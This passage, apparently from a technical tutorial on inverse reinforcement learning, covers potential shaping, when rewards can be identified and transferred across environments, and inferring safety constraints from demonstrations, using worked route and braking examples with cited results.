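*Potential shaping*, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999, is less obvious. Choose any number Φ(s), called a potential, for each state. Then add the discounted potential of the next state to each reward and subtract the potential of the current one:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

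Along a path s₀, s₁, s₂, … the discounted additions come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

When the discounted shaping rewards are summed over t steps, every potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. This leaves −Φ(s₀) and γᵗΦ(sₜ), and the second term shrinks to zero as t grows. Shaping therefore changes the value of every policy from s₀ by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), and does not change which policy is best.

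The two-route example has no discounting, so the potential of the last state keeps its full weight, and Φ has to be the same at the destination and in the hazard. The midpoint of the short route can have any potential. If it is −5 and all the others are 0, the reward for the first step on the short route is −6 instead of −1, and the reward for the second step rises by 5, whether or not it ends in the hazard.

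The proof doesn't mention transition probabilities, so shaping in this form does no damage when they change. It does depend on the discount factor. If the planner shapes with γ₁ and the agent then plans with γ₂, the terms no longer cancel, and what remains is

−Φ(s₀) + (γ₁ − γ₂)[Φ(s₁) + γ₂Φ(s₂) + γ₂²Φ(s₃) + …].

The part in brackets acts as an extra reward for visiting states with high potential. Since the potentials can be as large as we like, even a tiny difference between γ₁ and γ₂ can change the best policy.

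*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) adds another kind of change, *S′-redistribution*, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. With p = 0.1 and C = 50, the second step of the short route leads to +10 nine times in ten and −50 one time in ten, an average of 4. A reward of 0 for arriving by the short route and +40 for the hazard gives the same average. The short route is worth 2 either way, so the traveller takes the long one under both rewards and an observer sees no difference.

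If p rises to 0.2, the short route is worth −4 under the true reward but 6 under the redistributed one. A planner who had inferred the redistributed reward would now send the agent down the short route because the road has become more dangerous.

### What each behaviour model identifies

Skalse and Abate show that the feasible set is very large even when the demonstrator is exactly optimal and the planner has watched long enough to know every optimal action in every state. The planner can assign any value to each state, then choose any rewards that make the optimal actions reach those values and the others fall short. All these rewards have the same optimal policies, but they usually rank the remaining policies differently. If the traveller's favourite of three roads closes, the planner doesn't know which of the other two the traveller would prefer. A demonstrator who breaks ties by always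 taking the same action reveals even less, because the planner can't tell that the other action was just as good.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out what a noisy demonstrator reveals, using the maximum causal entropy model. In this model the probability of an action is

π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / τ),

where the *temperature* τ measures how noisy the demonstrator is. Taking logarithms gives Q(s, a) = V(s) + τ log π(a | s). Since Q is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state,

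R(s, a) = τ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

The policy determines the first term but doesn't restrict V, so any choice of V produces a reward that fits. In the four-by-three grid, nine squares have four moves each, which makes 36 unknown rewards. The probabilities in each square add up to 1, so the policy supplies three independent numbers per square, or 27 in total. That leaves nine unknowns, one for each square.

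The terms with V are potential shaping again, except that they average over the next state using the transition probabilities of the demonstrator's environment. A reward of this form therefore depends on that environment, and the terms may no longer cancel in a new one.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces the same result to 2002 work by the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar. Economists commonly supply the missing numbers by assuming the reward of one action in every state, often setting it to zero. If the assumption is wrong, the inferred reward still fits the behaviour but may fail in a new environment. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions and adds that behaviour doesn't restrict the reward in situations that never arise.

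| Behaviour model | What the full policy determines, in the same environment | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Exact optimality, with every optimal action known | Which policies are optimal | The ranking of the rest, and all the margins |
| Noisy choice between actions, temperature known | The ranking of all policies and the differences in their values | Shaping and redistribution |
| Maximum causal entropy, temperature known | The same | The same |

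Without the temperature, a planner can recover the reward only up to a positive scale factor, because doubling both the rewards and the temperature leaves every probability unchanged. Changing this factor doesn't change the ranking of policies.

### When noise helps

As in the Bayesian example, the planner can estimate the difference in value between two options from a noisy demonstrator's mistakes, but only if it sees enough of them. With C = 50, p = 0.1 and a temperature of 1, the traveller takes the worse route on about 12 per cent of trips, and a few hundred trips give a good estimate of the difference, which is 2. At a temperature of 0.1, the traveller takes the worse route about once in 485 million trips. This traveller is optimal for practical purposes, so the planner learns only that C is at least 30.

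The demonstrator's actions must also affect which states it reaches, or its behaviour won't show which states have higher rewards. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a world in which every action leads to every state with equal probability, and one state has a reward 10 higher than the others. The demonstrator can't make reaching that state more likely, so it acts at random, just as it would if all the states had the same reward.

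Behaviour can reveal much more about the reward when the demonstrator has a deadline. If the problem stops after T steps, the remainder γᵀΦ(s_T) in the shaping proof doesn't vanish, and it depends on where the agent is when time runs out, so shaping changes how the demonstrator behaves near the end. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues study this case for problems without chance outcomes, where the reward doesn't change over time. They draw a graph with a node for each pair of state and action, and an arrow to every pair that can come next. If the agent can get from any node to any other, behaviour under a long enough deadline determines the reward up to a constant, unless some number greater than 1 divides the length of every loop.

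The exception covers an agent that moves one square at a time on a chessboard and can never stand still. Adding 1 to the reward on every white square and subtracting 1 on every black square changes the total reward by the same amount for all trips of the same length from the same start, so an observer can't detect the change from the trip the agent chooses. Letting the agent wait on just one square removes this ambiguity. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues recommend that a neuroscientist inferring what mice want from how they run a maze use a design that lets the mouse stay where it is. Cao and colleagues extend the result to actions with random outcomes, provided the available actions are varied enough.

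Another way to shrink the feasible set is to assume that the reward depends only on the state. Cao and colleagues give exact conditions under which this assumption also determines the reward up to a constant, but they warn that an observed policy may not fit any such reward.

### The traveller on a different road

If the step cost and the arrival reward are known in the two-route example, the planner has only C to infer, which removes most of the ambiguity. But only some conclusions carry over when p changes. As before, the traveller is exactly optimal, and the planner has seen one trip at p = 0.1.

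| Chance of an accident on the new road | Break-even penalty | Best route if the traveller took the long one (C is at least 30) | Best route if the traveller took the short one (C is at most 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | Long | Unknown |
| 0.1 | 30 | Long | Short |
| 0.02 | 190 | Unknown | Short |

Someone who avoids a 10 per cent risk will also avoid a 20 per cent risk, since a C of at least 30 is well above 10. But the same person might accept a 2 per cent risk, as they would if C is 50 but not if it is 500. If they instead make the short trip, this shows that they would also take any safer road, but not whether they would take a more dangerous one. A later section covers what the planner should do in the open cases.

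Without the assumption about the other rewards, even the settled entries would be in doubt. Skalse and Abate prove that, for all three behaviour models in the earlier table, a reward inferred in one environment is not guaranteed to have the right optimal policies if the transition probabilities or the discount factor change. Their measure of the distance between two rewards runs from 0 to 1 and limits the possible regret. The feasible set always has a width of 1, the maximum, in the new environment, however small the change.

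A tiny change in a road can matter a great deal because the theorem doesn't limit the size of the rewards. For example, suppose there is a bonus of 9 for ending in the hazard and a penalty of 1 for arriving by the short route. At p = 0.1 the two average to zero, so adding or subtracting a hundred copies of them changes nothing that an observer can see. At p = 0.11 they average 0.1, so the hundred copies add 10 to the value of the short route or subtract 10 from it. With C = 50, that is enough to make the short route clearly the best or clearly the worst.

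*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) proves that if the planner can rule out very large rewards, a reward inferred from one noisy demonstrator works nearly as well in environments close to the original. The possible loss grows with the square of the range of rewards the planner allows, so a planner who knows roughly how large the rewards are can rely on the result for bigger changes.

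### Watching the same demonstrator in two environments

Once the planner has seen an optimal traveller choose a route on one road, only a trip on a different road can narrow the range of possible values for the penalty C. Suppose the traveller takes the long route at p = 0.1, where the break-even penalty is 30, and the short one at p = 0.05, where it is 70. Then C lies between 30 and 70. The planner can now predict that the traveller will take the short route at p = 0.02, which the first trip left open, without having seen anyone use that road. To narrow the range further, the planner could watch the traveller at p = 1/15, where the break-even penalty is 50.

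With a noisy traveller, two roads can reveal more than C. Let a step cost c and arrival pay A, and suppose the planner doesn't know c, A or C. The long route is better than the short one by

p(A + C) − 4c.

Suppose the temperature is 1 and the traveller takes the long route on 88 per cent of trips at p = 0.1 and on 27 per cent at p = 0.05. The logarithms of the odds are 2 and −1, so

0.1(A + C) − 4c = 2 and 0.05(A + C) − 4c = −1.

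The solution is A + C = 60 and c = 1. No choice of p will determine A and C individually, because raising A by 5 and lowering C by 5 adds 5 to every trip, however it ends. The planner can predict the route on any other road without knowing them individually, but it would need to know them if the traveller could also stay at home.

Cao and colleagues prove more generally that a planner can usually determine the reward up to a constant if it knows a noisy demonstrator's policies under two sets of transition probabilities or two discount factors. The formula above gives one expression for the reward in each environment, and the two must be equal. In the grid, this gives 36 equations for 18 unknowns, nine values for each environment. The method works if the solutions differ only by a constant. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* credits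 Rolland and colleagues (2022) with showing how to check this condition from the rank of a matrix. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2022 proof that sufficiently independent environments guarantee transfer even when they don't determine the reward completely, as with A and C here.

The theorem assumes perfect knowledge of both policies. With a thousand trips on each of the two roads, the standard error of A + C is about 2.4, which is small enough for most purposes. If the second road has p = 0.099 instead of 0.05, the equations still have a unique solution, but the standard error rises to about 137, which makes the estimate of 60 useless.

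Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example where this goes badly wrong. There are two states, and the second gives a reward of 1. In the first environment, the demonstrator's actions have no effect on which state it moves to. In the second environment, they have a very slight effect, which is enough to satisfy the rank condition. The reward with its sign reversed fits the demonstrator's behaviour perfectly in the first environment and almost perfectly in the second. In a third environment, where an agent in the second state can choose whether to stay, the reversed reward gives it an incentive to leave.

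They therefore replace the yes-or-no condition with an angle. Each reward function is a point in a space with one dimension for each state-action pair. The reward changes that don't affect behaviour in one environment form a flat surface in this space, and those that don't affect behaviour in the other environment form a second. Both surfaces contain the constant shifts. Apart from this shared direction, the smallest angle between the surfaces is the *second principal angle*, θ. If θ is zero, the surfaces share another direction, and no amount of data from these two environments can determine the reward along it.

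Suppose both demonstrators come within δ of optimal under the inferred reward. Then an agent that plans with this reward, in any environment with the same states and actions, loses at most

δ / (κ sin²(θ/2)),

where κ depends on the problem and the type of noise. The loss here includes the bonus for randomness in the maximum-entropy model. Reducing the angle from 60 to 6 degrees makes the bound about 90 times larger.

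The formula is more useful for comparing pairs of environments than for predicting the actual loss, because κ can be very small. For the usual entropy model with γ = 0.9, rewards of at most 1 and a temperature of 1, one factor in the bound is e²⁰, or about 485 million. The factor grows as the demonstrator becomes more consistent, which fits the earlier point about rare mistakes. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that these constants tend to be large and leave open whether they can be improved.

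Their experiment supports the comparison. Two simulated demonstrators cross a grid towards the same reward, one with a wind blowing north and the other with a wind blowing east. A stronger wind makes the two environments differ more and increases the angle. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour varied the chance of a gust from 1 to 100 per cent and the number of demonstrations from a thousand to a million. They then tested the inferred rewards with a south wind, and with no wind but the actions switched around. Stronger winds during the demonstrations led to more accurate rewards and smaller losses in both tests.

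### Choosing which environment to watch

If the planner can choose where to watch the demonstrator, it should choose environments where the demonstrator's behaviour will most reduce its uncertainty about the reward. For the noisy traveller with C = 50, a temperature of 1 and known values for the other rewards, one trip at p = 0.08 gives as much information about C as about 63 trips at p = 0.02 or about 102 at p = 0.2. On the last two roads the traveller nearly always makes the same choice, so watching another trip adds little. If C were 350, the most informative roads would have p between 0.01 and 0.02, so the planner has to know roughly what C is before it can choose a good road for estimating it.

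Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, address this in two phases. The planner can request demonstrations in any environment on a fixed list. In the first phase, it requests them from each environment in turn until it has a rough estimate of the reward. In the second, it uses that estimate to calculate how much each environment would reveal about what is still uncertain in the reward, and requests the next demonstration in the environment that would reveal the most. It updates the estimate after each round.

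After n rounds, the largest loss in any environment on the list has a proven bound of order 1/n, ignoring logarithmic factors, so doubling the number of demonstrations roughly halves the bound. The length of the list affects only the first phase, so a planner with many redundant environments doesn't have to keep visiting them all.

The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the demonstrator follows the maximum-entropy model with a known temperature. If the demonstrator deviates from it, the bound gains a term proportional to how suboptimal the demonstrator is. Environments that aren't on the list may add a further error that no amount of data removes. For example, if every road on the list is perfectly safe, C cannot be inferred from any number of trips.

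In one experiment, Villin and colleagues generated random MDPs with 20 states and five actions, with ten environments on each list. After 100 demonstrations, they tested the inferred rewards in 1,000 new environments. The table shows the largest loss, multiplied by 100. The first column is for lists whose environments differ from one another to a similar degree, and the second is for lists that include near-duplicates and outliers.

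| Method | Evenly different environments | Unevenly different environments |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Two phases | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Earlier method for choosing environments | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward inferred from one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Policy copied from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Actively choosing environments helps most when those on the list differ in what they reveal, and has no advantage when they all reveal the same thing. In the last two rows, a reward inferred from a single environment did worse in new ones than copying the demonstrator. This is a reason for caution about the usual argument for inferring rewards, that they transfer better than policies do.

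The largest saving came in a second experiment, with a list of 100 random mazes that shared three goals of unknown value. Choosing mazes actively from the start did as well with 20 demonstrations as going through them in turn did with 100. The claim that the approach needs up to five times fewer demonstrations comes from this result, but the proof doesn't cover this version, which skips the first phase. The two-phase version caught up after about 60 demonstrations. Villin and colleagues think their first phase is longer than it needs to be. They set it to a third of the demonstrations because the length required by the theory depends on the unknown reward.

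The active method often chose mazes in which walls blocked all three goals. A demonstrator in such a maze wanders at random, so the planner learns that the ordinary squares all have the same reward.

All these tests used small simulated problems. The planner has to solve a planning problem for every environment it has used, and changing the environment must be easier than collecting a demonstration. Villin and colleagues suggest a robotics laboratory that can vary the weight of the objects a robot handles, or a driving simulator that can vary the state of the road. With real traffic, the planner usually has to wait for a repair or a closure to change the roads.

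## Learning which states are hazardous from demonstrations

So far the planner has been given the hazard's location and has had to infer only its severity. Often the location is also unknown, and demonstrations give little direct evidence of it because people who know about a hazard avoid it. A record of a thousand trips on the long route contains no visits to the short route, or to a safe field that is out of the way on the far side of town. A planner that avoids every unvisited state will avoid the field needlessly, while one that ignores the gaps in the record may send the agent into the hazard.

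The demonstrator's reward function helps an observer distinguish states avoided because they are hazardous from states that are merely out of the way. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a goal that can be reached by either of two bridges. The lower bridge is on the shorter route, but a lion lives there, and the reward function doesn't include the lion. An expert takes the longer route. This is a mistake according to the reward function alone, so an observer can infer that there is some reason to avoid the lower bridge without knowing what it is. The observer needs no such reason to explain why the expert avoids a field that is out of the way.

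### Routes the demonstrator passed up

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into an algorithm. The planner has the ordinary reward function, a record of trips and a map that doesn't show the hazards. It looks for states, actions or features that the demonstrator treats as forbidden. Forbidding them is the same as setting a constraint with a cap of zero.

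The algorithm uses the model of path choice from maximum-entropy IRL. Suppose the short route, the long route and a twelve-step scenic route all look safe on the map.

| Route | Reward according to the map | Predicted share of trips | Share if the short route is forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 8 | 98.2% | 0 |
| Long | 4 | 1.8% | 99.75% |
| Scenic | −2 | 0.004% | 0.25% |

The traveller takes the long route every time. Forbidding the short route makes each of these trips about 55 times as probable, whereas forbidding only the scenic route makes almost no difference. Before either route is forbidden, the model predicts many short trips and hardly any scenic ones, so only the absence of short trips needs explaining. In general, the best single constraint is the one that rules out the largest share of predicted trips without ruling out any that the demonstrator made.

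The planner also needs a rule for when to stop adding constraints. Forbidding the scenic route as well would raise the last column's 99.75 per cent to 100, and a planner that may forbid any combination of states and actions will always fit the demonstrations best by forbidding everything the demonstrator didn't do. Scobee and Sastry therefore add one constraint at a time and stop when the next would barely improve the fit. They measure the fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the observed and predicted trips, which here is minus the logarithm of the long route's predicted share. Forbidding the short route lowers the divergence by 4.02, and then forbidding the scenic route would lower it by 0.0025. Their threshold is 0.1, so the planner forbids only the short route.

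They don't use the probability of the whole record for this purpose because it depends on the number of trips. After a thousand trips, forbidding the scenic route would make the record about 12 times as probable, even though it would hardly change the prediction for any one trip.

On a larger map the planner can't list every path, so it calculates the share of predicted trips that pass through each state at least once. The occupancy measure is unsuitable because it counts a trip twice if the trip visits the same state twice. Among the states that no demonstration visits, the planner forbids the one with the largest share, then recalculates and repeats. Choosing constraints one by one can miss the best combination, but the chosen set always rules out at least 63 per cent as much predicted probability as the best set of the same size. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement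 Learning* (2024) uses a penalty on the size of the set to express the same preference for few constraints.

Scobee and Sastry tested the algorithm on 100 simulated trips from the bottom left to the bottom right of a nine-by-nine grid. It missed one real constraint, a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because an agent with that destination would almost never make the move even if it were allowed. With a different destination, a planner relying on the inferred constraints might use the forbidden move.

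They also inferred the ordinary reward from people crossing an empty space, then recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor there. The algorithm detected an obstacle in the middle but marked only some of its squares. The marked squares made the rest of the obstacle unlikely to be visited. The algorithm also wrongly marked three squares outside the obstacle.

The method relies heavily on the planner knowing the ordinary reward. If the traveller avoids the short route because it is ugly, the planner will classify it as forbidden. Yang and Sibai (2025) use constraint inference to train safety filters in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*. They point out that the inferred constraint is too cautious when an expert departs from the assumed behaviour for reasons other than safety. A careless demonstrator makes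 the constraint too permissive, because a single trip through a state is enough for the planner to classify it as allowed.

The path model is also exact only when actions have deterministic outcomes. In the original two-route example, the short route is merely risky, and a ban on it doesn't depend on p. If repairs reduce p from 0.1 to 0.02, a traveller with C = 50 will start to use the short route, but a planner that has inferred a ban will still avoid it.

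### Evidence from several tasks

If a demonstrator passes up a higher-reward route, that route must contain at least one forbidden state, but we can't tell which one from this choice alone. Suppose the demonstrator avoids a short route that crosses a bridge and then a yard. If someone on a different errand walks through the yard, the bridge must be forbidden. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) automates this reasoning. It samples paths with higher reward than the demonstrated ones, then solves an integer programme for a set of unsafe states that includes at least one state from every higher-reward path and none from the demonstrated paths. *DEMONSTRATE* (2025) applies similar logic to robot control.

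*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) uses neural networks for problems with too many states to label one by one. Its example is a kitchen robot that shouldn't break plates, whether it is making toast or washing up. The algorithm alternates between computing the best policy for each task under the current constraint and changing the constraint to penalise those policies as heavily as possible compared with the demonstrators'. With only one task, the learned constraint tends to forbid everything the demonstrator didn't do. Demonstrators doing other tasks visit other states, which shows that those states are safe.

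Even so, identifying the constraint exactly takes highly varied demonstrations. Kim, Swamy and colleagues prove that it can be identified with as many independent demonstrator policies as there are state-action pairs, provided the constraint reduces the demonstrator's reward in every task. In the four-by-three grid, that would be 36 policies. They consider exact recovery the wrong goal for realistic problems and prove a weaker result, that in the demonstrated task a policy planned with the inferred constraint earns at least as much reward as the demonstrator and, with enough computation, breaks the true constraint hardly any more often.

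They contrast this with a method by David Lindner and colleagues that doesn't require a known reward, because it treats all unseen behaviour as unsafe and only mixes the demonstrated policies. This method is safer if the assumed reward is wrong, but it may perform very badly on a new task.

### Simulated shortcuts

Many methods learn about hazards by letting an agent explore or by using records that include accidents. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) uses only safe demonstrations and simulates alternatives to them.

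The method first trains a model of how the system moves. It then takes a short stretch of a demonstration, changes the controls at random and simulates the result. If the altered stretch receives more reward than the original, the method trains a second network to mark the states in the altered stretch as unsafe. The comparison includes an estimate of the reward from the rest of the trip, because driving faster may increase the reward for a few seconds but leave the car in a bad position.

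The justification is a proof by contradiction. If an altered stretch earned more and broke no constraint, the demonstrator could have followed it and then continued in the best permitted way, so the demonstration wouldn't have been optimal. The proof assumes a perfect demonstrator and a perfect model, and shows only that at least one step in the stretch breaks the constraint. Zhang and colleagues train on the average over all the steps, which they justify by checking that most states on the selected stretches are unsafe.

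They combine this with a generalised Lagrange multiplier. If a small change to the demonstrator's path would raise the reward and the demonstrator doesn't make it, a constraint must be preventing the change at that point.

Zhang and colleagues planned routes through four simulated mazes using the inferred hazards, then measured the fraction of time the vehicle spent in the real hazards. They compared their method with ICSDICE, an earlier method also given demonstrations that might break the constraint.

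| Maze | ICSDICE | Zhang and colleagues | True hazards known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 17.4% | 4.2% | 1.8% |
| Wide | 20.0% | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| Disk | 14.0% | 8.0% | 0% |
| Zigzag | 20.9% | 9.3% | 6.0% |

The last column has some nonzero values because the vehicle sometimes cuts corners. On five simulated robots, the new method reduced violations by 35 to 97 per cent compared with ICSDICE, though three of the robots also earned less reward. An 8 per cent violation rate would still be unacceptable for most real hazards. The model of movement is trained only on safe trips, so it is likely to be least accurate near the hazards, a weakness that is hard to avoid without unsafe data.

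Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, penalize states unlike any in the demonstrations rather than trying to identify which states are hazardous. In an unfamiliar state, the agent receives a penalty instead of the task reward, and training discourages it from valuing that state more highly than the most similar demonstrated one. The agent therefore seldom favors an unfamiliar shortcut, but it can still cross unfamiliar states to get back to safety. Because it learns partly by acting, it may enter real hazards while learning.

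### States from which failure is inevitable

Suppose a car is heading straight for a wall at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 40 metres to stop, so if it is only 30 metres away, it will hit the wall. A competent driver avoids this state as carefully as the collision itself.

*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that constraint inference therefore recovers the set of states from which no driver could be sure of avoiding failure, which control engineers call the *backward reachable tube*. This set is larger than the *failure set*, which here consists of the states where the car has hit the wall.

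A driver who never hits the wall never enters a state from which a collision is inevitable. A driver who never enters such a state also never hits the wall, because the collision itself is one of those states. The rule against hitting the wall and the rule against entering any of those states therefore permit exactly the same policies. The best policy is the same under both, and no amount of safe driving can show which rule the driver has in mind.

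Qadri and colleagues then prove that an ideal version of the algorithm finds exactly the larger set if the demonstrators sometimes visit every state from which they can still escape. Real demonstrators leave many safe states unvisited, so the inferred set may be even larger.

Qadri and colleagues tested this with two simulated cars that had to get past a round obstacle. The more agile car could change its speed and direction about twice as fast as the other. From roughly 200 demonstrations for each car, the algorithm inferred a region that resembled the one they had calculated directly from the car's dynamics. For the agile car, the inferred region was nearly the same as the obstacle itself. Qadri and colleagues think earlier researchers mistook the inferred constraint for the hazard because those researchers mostly tested agile systems.

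### An agent that brakes or steers differently

An inferred constraint therefore depends on the demonstrator's vehicle as well as on where the hazards are. The table shows what happens when an agent with different brakes uses the constraint, again at 20 metres per second.

| Demonstrator's braking (m/s²) | Agent's braking (m/s²) | Distance the inferred rule requires | Distance the agent needs |
|---|---|---|---|
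| 5 | 5 | 40 m | 40 m |
| 5 | 8 | 40 m | 25 m |
| 8 | 5 | 25 m | 40 m |

An agent with better brakes than the demonstrator keeps 15 metres further away than it has to. That may only waste time, but on a crowded road it could leave the agent with no way through.

At 30 metres, the agent in the last row is obeying the inferred rule, but with its worse brakes it can no longer stop in time. Checking that the current state is permitted isn't enough, so the agent has to plan ahead using its own braking ability and start slowing down at 40 metres.

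Qadri and colleagues argue that a less agile agent that does plan ahead will generally be too cautious, because it adds its own safety margin to the demonstrator's. That doesn't happen in this example. When the agent brakes from 40 metres away, it has 10 metres left when it has slowed to 10 metres per second, and the rule requires only 6.25. The same holds whenever the demonstrator's vehicle can do everything the agent's can, since any path that is safe for the agent is then safe for the demonstrator too. The margins can add up if each vehicle can do something the other can't, for example if one brakes better and the other steers better.

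As a remedy, Qadri and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations from vehicles with different dynamics, inferring a constraint from each, and keeping only the states that every constraint forbids. Villin and colleagues similarly combine environments to infer rewards that transfer. For the two cars in the table, the shared rule would be the 25-metre one, so the most agile demonstrator limits how close the result can get to the true hazard. Qadri and colleagues haven't tested the idea. They also suggest defining constraints on features that don't depend on the vehicle, such as contact with an obstacle.

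### Teaching by demonstration

A demonstrator who knows someone is learning can make hazards easier to identify. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho and colleagues compare cooking a chicken for dinner with showing a beginner how to cook one. The teacher might make a point of washing their hands in full view after touching the raw meat.

Their model builds on Bayesian IRL. A person who is simply doing the task chooses noisily among good actions, which gives each path a probability P_do(path | R) under the reward function R. An observer who assumes this and starts with no preference among the possible rewards believes in R with probability

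P_observe(R | path) = P_do(path | R) / Σ_R′ P_do(path | R′).

A teacher anticipates this inference and favours paths that lead the observer to the right reward:

P_show(path | R) ∝ P_observe(R | path)^α.

At α = 0 the teacher chooses at random, and as α grows the teacher increasingly picks the most informative path.

For example, suppose the goal is either X or Y, and two equally short paths lead to X. The inner path passes closer to Y. A person heading for X takes each path 45 per cent of the time. A person heading for Y mistakenly follows the inner path to X 8 per cent of the time and the outer path 2 per cent of the time. An observer who sees someone take the inner path is therefore 85 per cent sure that the goal is X, compared with 96 per cent for the outer path. If the same figures apply in reverse to the paths to Y, a teacher with α = 10 takes the outer path 77 per cent of the time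 and the inner path 23 per cent.

In their first experiment, Ho and colleagues tested this prediction with 60 people recruited online, excluding one for missing data. Players crossed a grid with three possible goals. They all first had to find the reward by exploring, and the experimenters later told them where it was. Some players then earned a bonus for reaching it, while others earned one based on how well a partner did after watching them.

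For two of the goals, the model predicts that teachers will prefer one direction of approach. To show that the goal is in the upper right, for instance, going up first is better, because going right first looks like a trip to the goal in the lower right. The teachers used the more informative approach on an average of 1.82 of the three trials per goal, compared with 1.05 for the other participants (F(1,57) = 16.17, p < 0.001). For the third goal, the model predicts no difference, but the teachers swerved more often than the others (p = 0.03). The researchers noticed this only when they looked at the paths, so it is weaker evidence.

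The second experiment used the coloured tiles described earlier. Each of the three colours could be safe or carry a 2-point penalty, which gives eight possible reward functions. Besides doubling back more, the teachers spread their visits over more of the safe colours. After reaching their first coloured tile, they made 87 per cent of their moves on coloured tiles, compared with 82 per cent for the others. Both differences are significant at the 0.01 level.

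These detours make the tiles a player avoids more informative. A player who walks straight to the goal may miss a purple tile simply because it was out of the way, but if a player steps on every orange and cyan tile and never on a purple one, purple is probably dangerous. This helps explain why the standard IRL algorithm learnt more from the teachers, even though it assumed that they were only doing the task.

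The teachers won as many points as the others, but only because extra steps carried no penalty in this game. In the two-route example, each step reduces the reward by 1, so a teacher would have to give up some reward to be informative.

### Mistaking doing for teaching

A learner that assumes it is watching a teacher can draw stronger conclusions, but they are wrong if the person is only doing the task. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) illustrates this with a robot that must learn whether it may walk on the grass. Pavement is always allowed. If grass is allowed too, a person who is just going somewhere uses each half the time, while a teacher always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed.

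Suppose the robot starts with even odds that the grass is forbidden, then sees someone use the pavement. The probability rises to two-thirds if the robot assumes the person is only doing the task, and to certainty if it assumes the person is teaching. If the person was teaching but the robot assumed otherwise, its belief is too weak, but five trips on the pavement raise it to 97 per cent. A robot that wrongly assumes teaching has no justification for its certainty, and further trips on the pavement will never correct it.

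Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry is general. Mistaking a teacher for a doer never gives a worse result than mistaking a doer for a teacher, as long as the learner responds optimally to the behaviour it assumes and the teacher helps a learner who assumes plain doing at least as much as a doer would. This follows because a learner who correctly assumes a doer does no better than one who mistakes a teacher for a doer, and no worse than one who mistakes a doer for a teacher.

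They then reanalysed the data from the coloured tiles. As the theorem predicts, assuming that people were teaching when they were only doing the task gave less accurate results than the opposite mistake. More surprisingly, assuming that people were only doing the task worked slightly better even for those who were trying to teach, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. One reason is that the teaching model described only 70 per cent of the would-be teachers better than the doing model did. In simulations with this mix of people, the accuracy of a learner that assumed teaching fell to 90 per cent, while a learner that assumed doing was hardly affected.

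This explains only part of the result, because the learner that assumed teaching was still the more accurate of the two in the simulations. Real teachers must differ from the model in other ways. Until there is a better model of them, it is sensible to ask demonstrators to teach but to interpret their paths as if they were only doing the task.

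## Demonstrators who err or are misunderstood

Suppose the traveller believes that the short route ends in the hazard 30 per cent of the time, but the true figure is 10 per cent. At p = 0.3 the break-even penalty is 4/0.3 − 10, or about 3.3, so taking the long route shows only that C is at least 3.3. An observer who assumes that the traveller knows the true p concludes that C is at least 30. The mistake is in the behaviour model, which has to describe what the demonstrator believes as well as how the demonstrator chooses, and it can occur even when the map, the record and the arithmetic are all correct.

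The table lists other ways to misread a single trip. The true p is always 0.1, and the observer assumes the traveller knows this, doesn't discount and always picks the better route.

| What is true of the traveller | Route taken | What the observer concludes | What the trip shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes that p is 0.3 | Long | C is at least 30 | C is at least 3.3 |
| Believes that p is 0.02 | Short | C is at most 30 | C is at most 190 |
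| Discounts each step at γ = 0.9 | Short | C is at most 30 | C is at most about 55 |
| Has never heard of the short route | Long | C is at least 30 | Nothing about C |

Underestimating the harm is the more dangerous mistake, and ordinary human failings can lead to it. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) cites psychological research showing that people overestimate their control over chance events and give too much weight to near-term rewards.

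Recording more trips doesn't correct the error. A noisy traveller with a temperature of 1 and a C of 10 who believes that p is 0.3 takes the long route on 88 per cent of trips. An observer who fits the noisy model with p = 0.1 estimates C at 50, and a longer record only makes that wrong estimate more precise. A planner who relies on it will choose the long route, worth 4, although the short route is worth 6 under the true reward.

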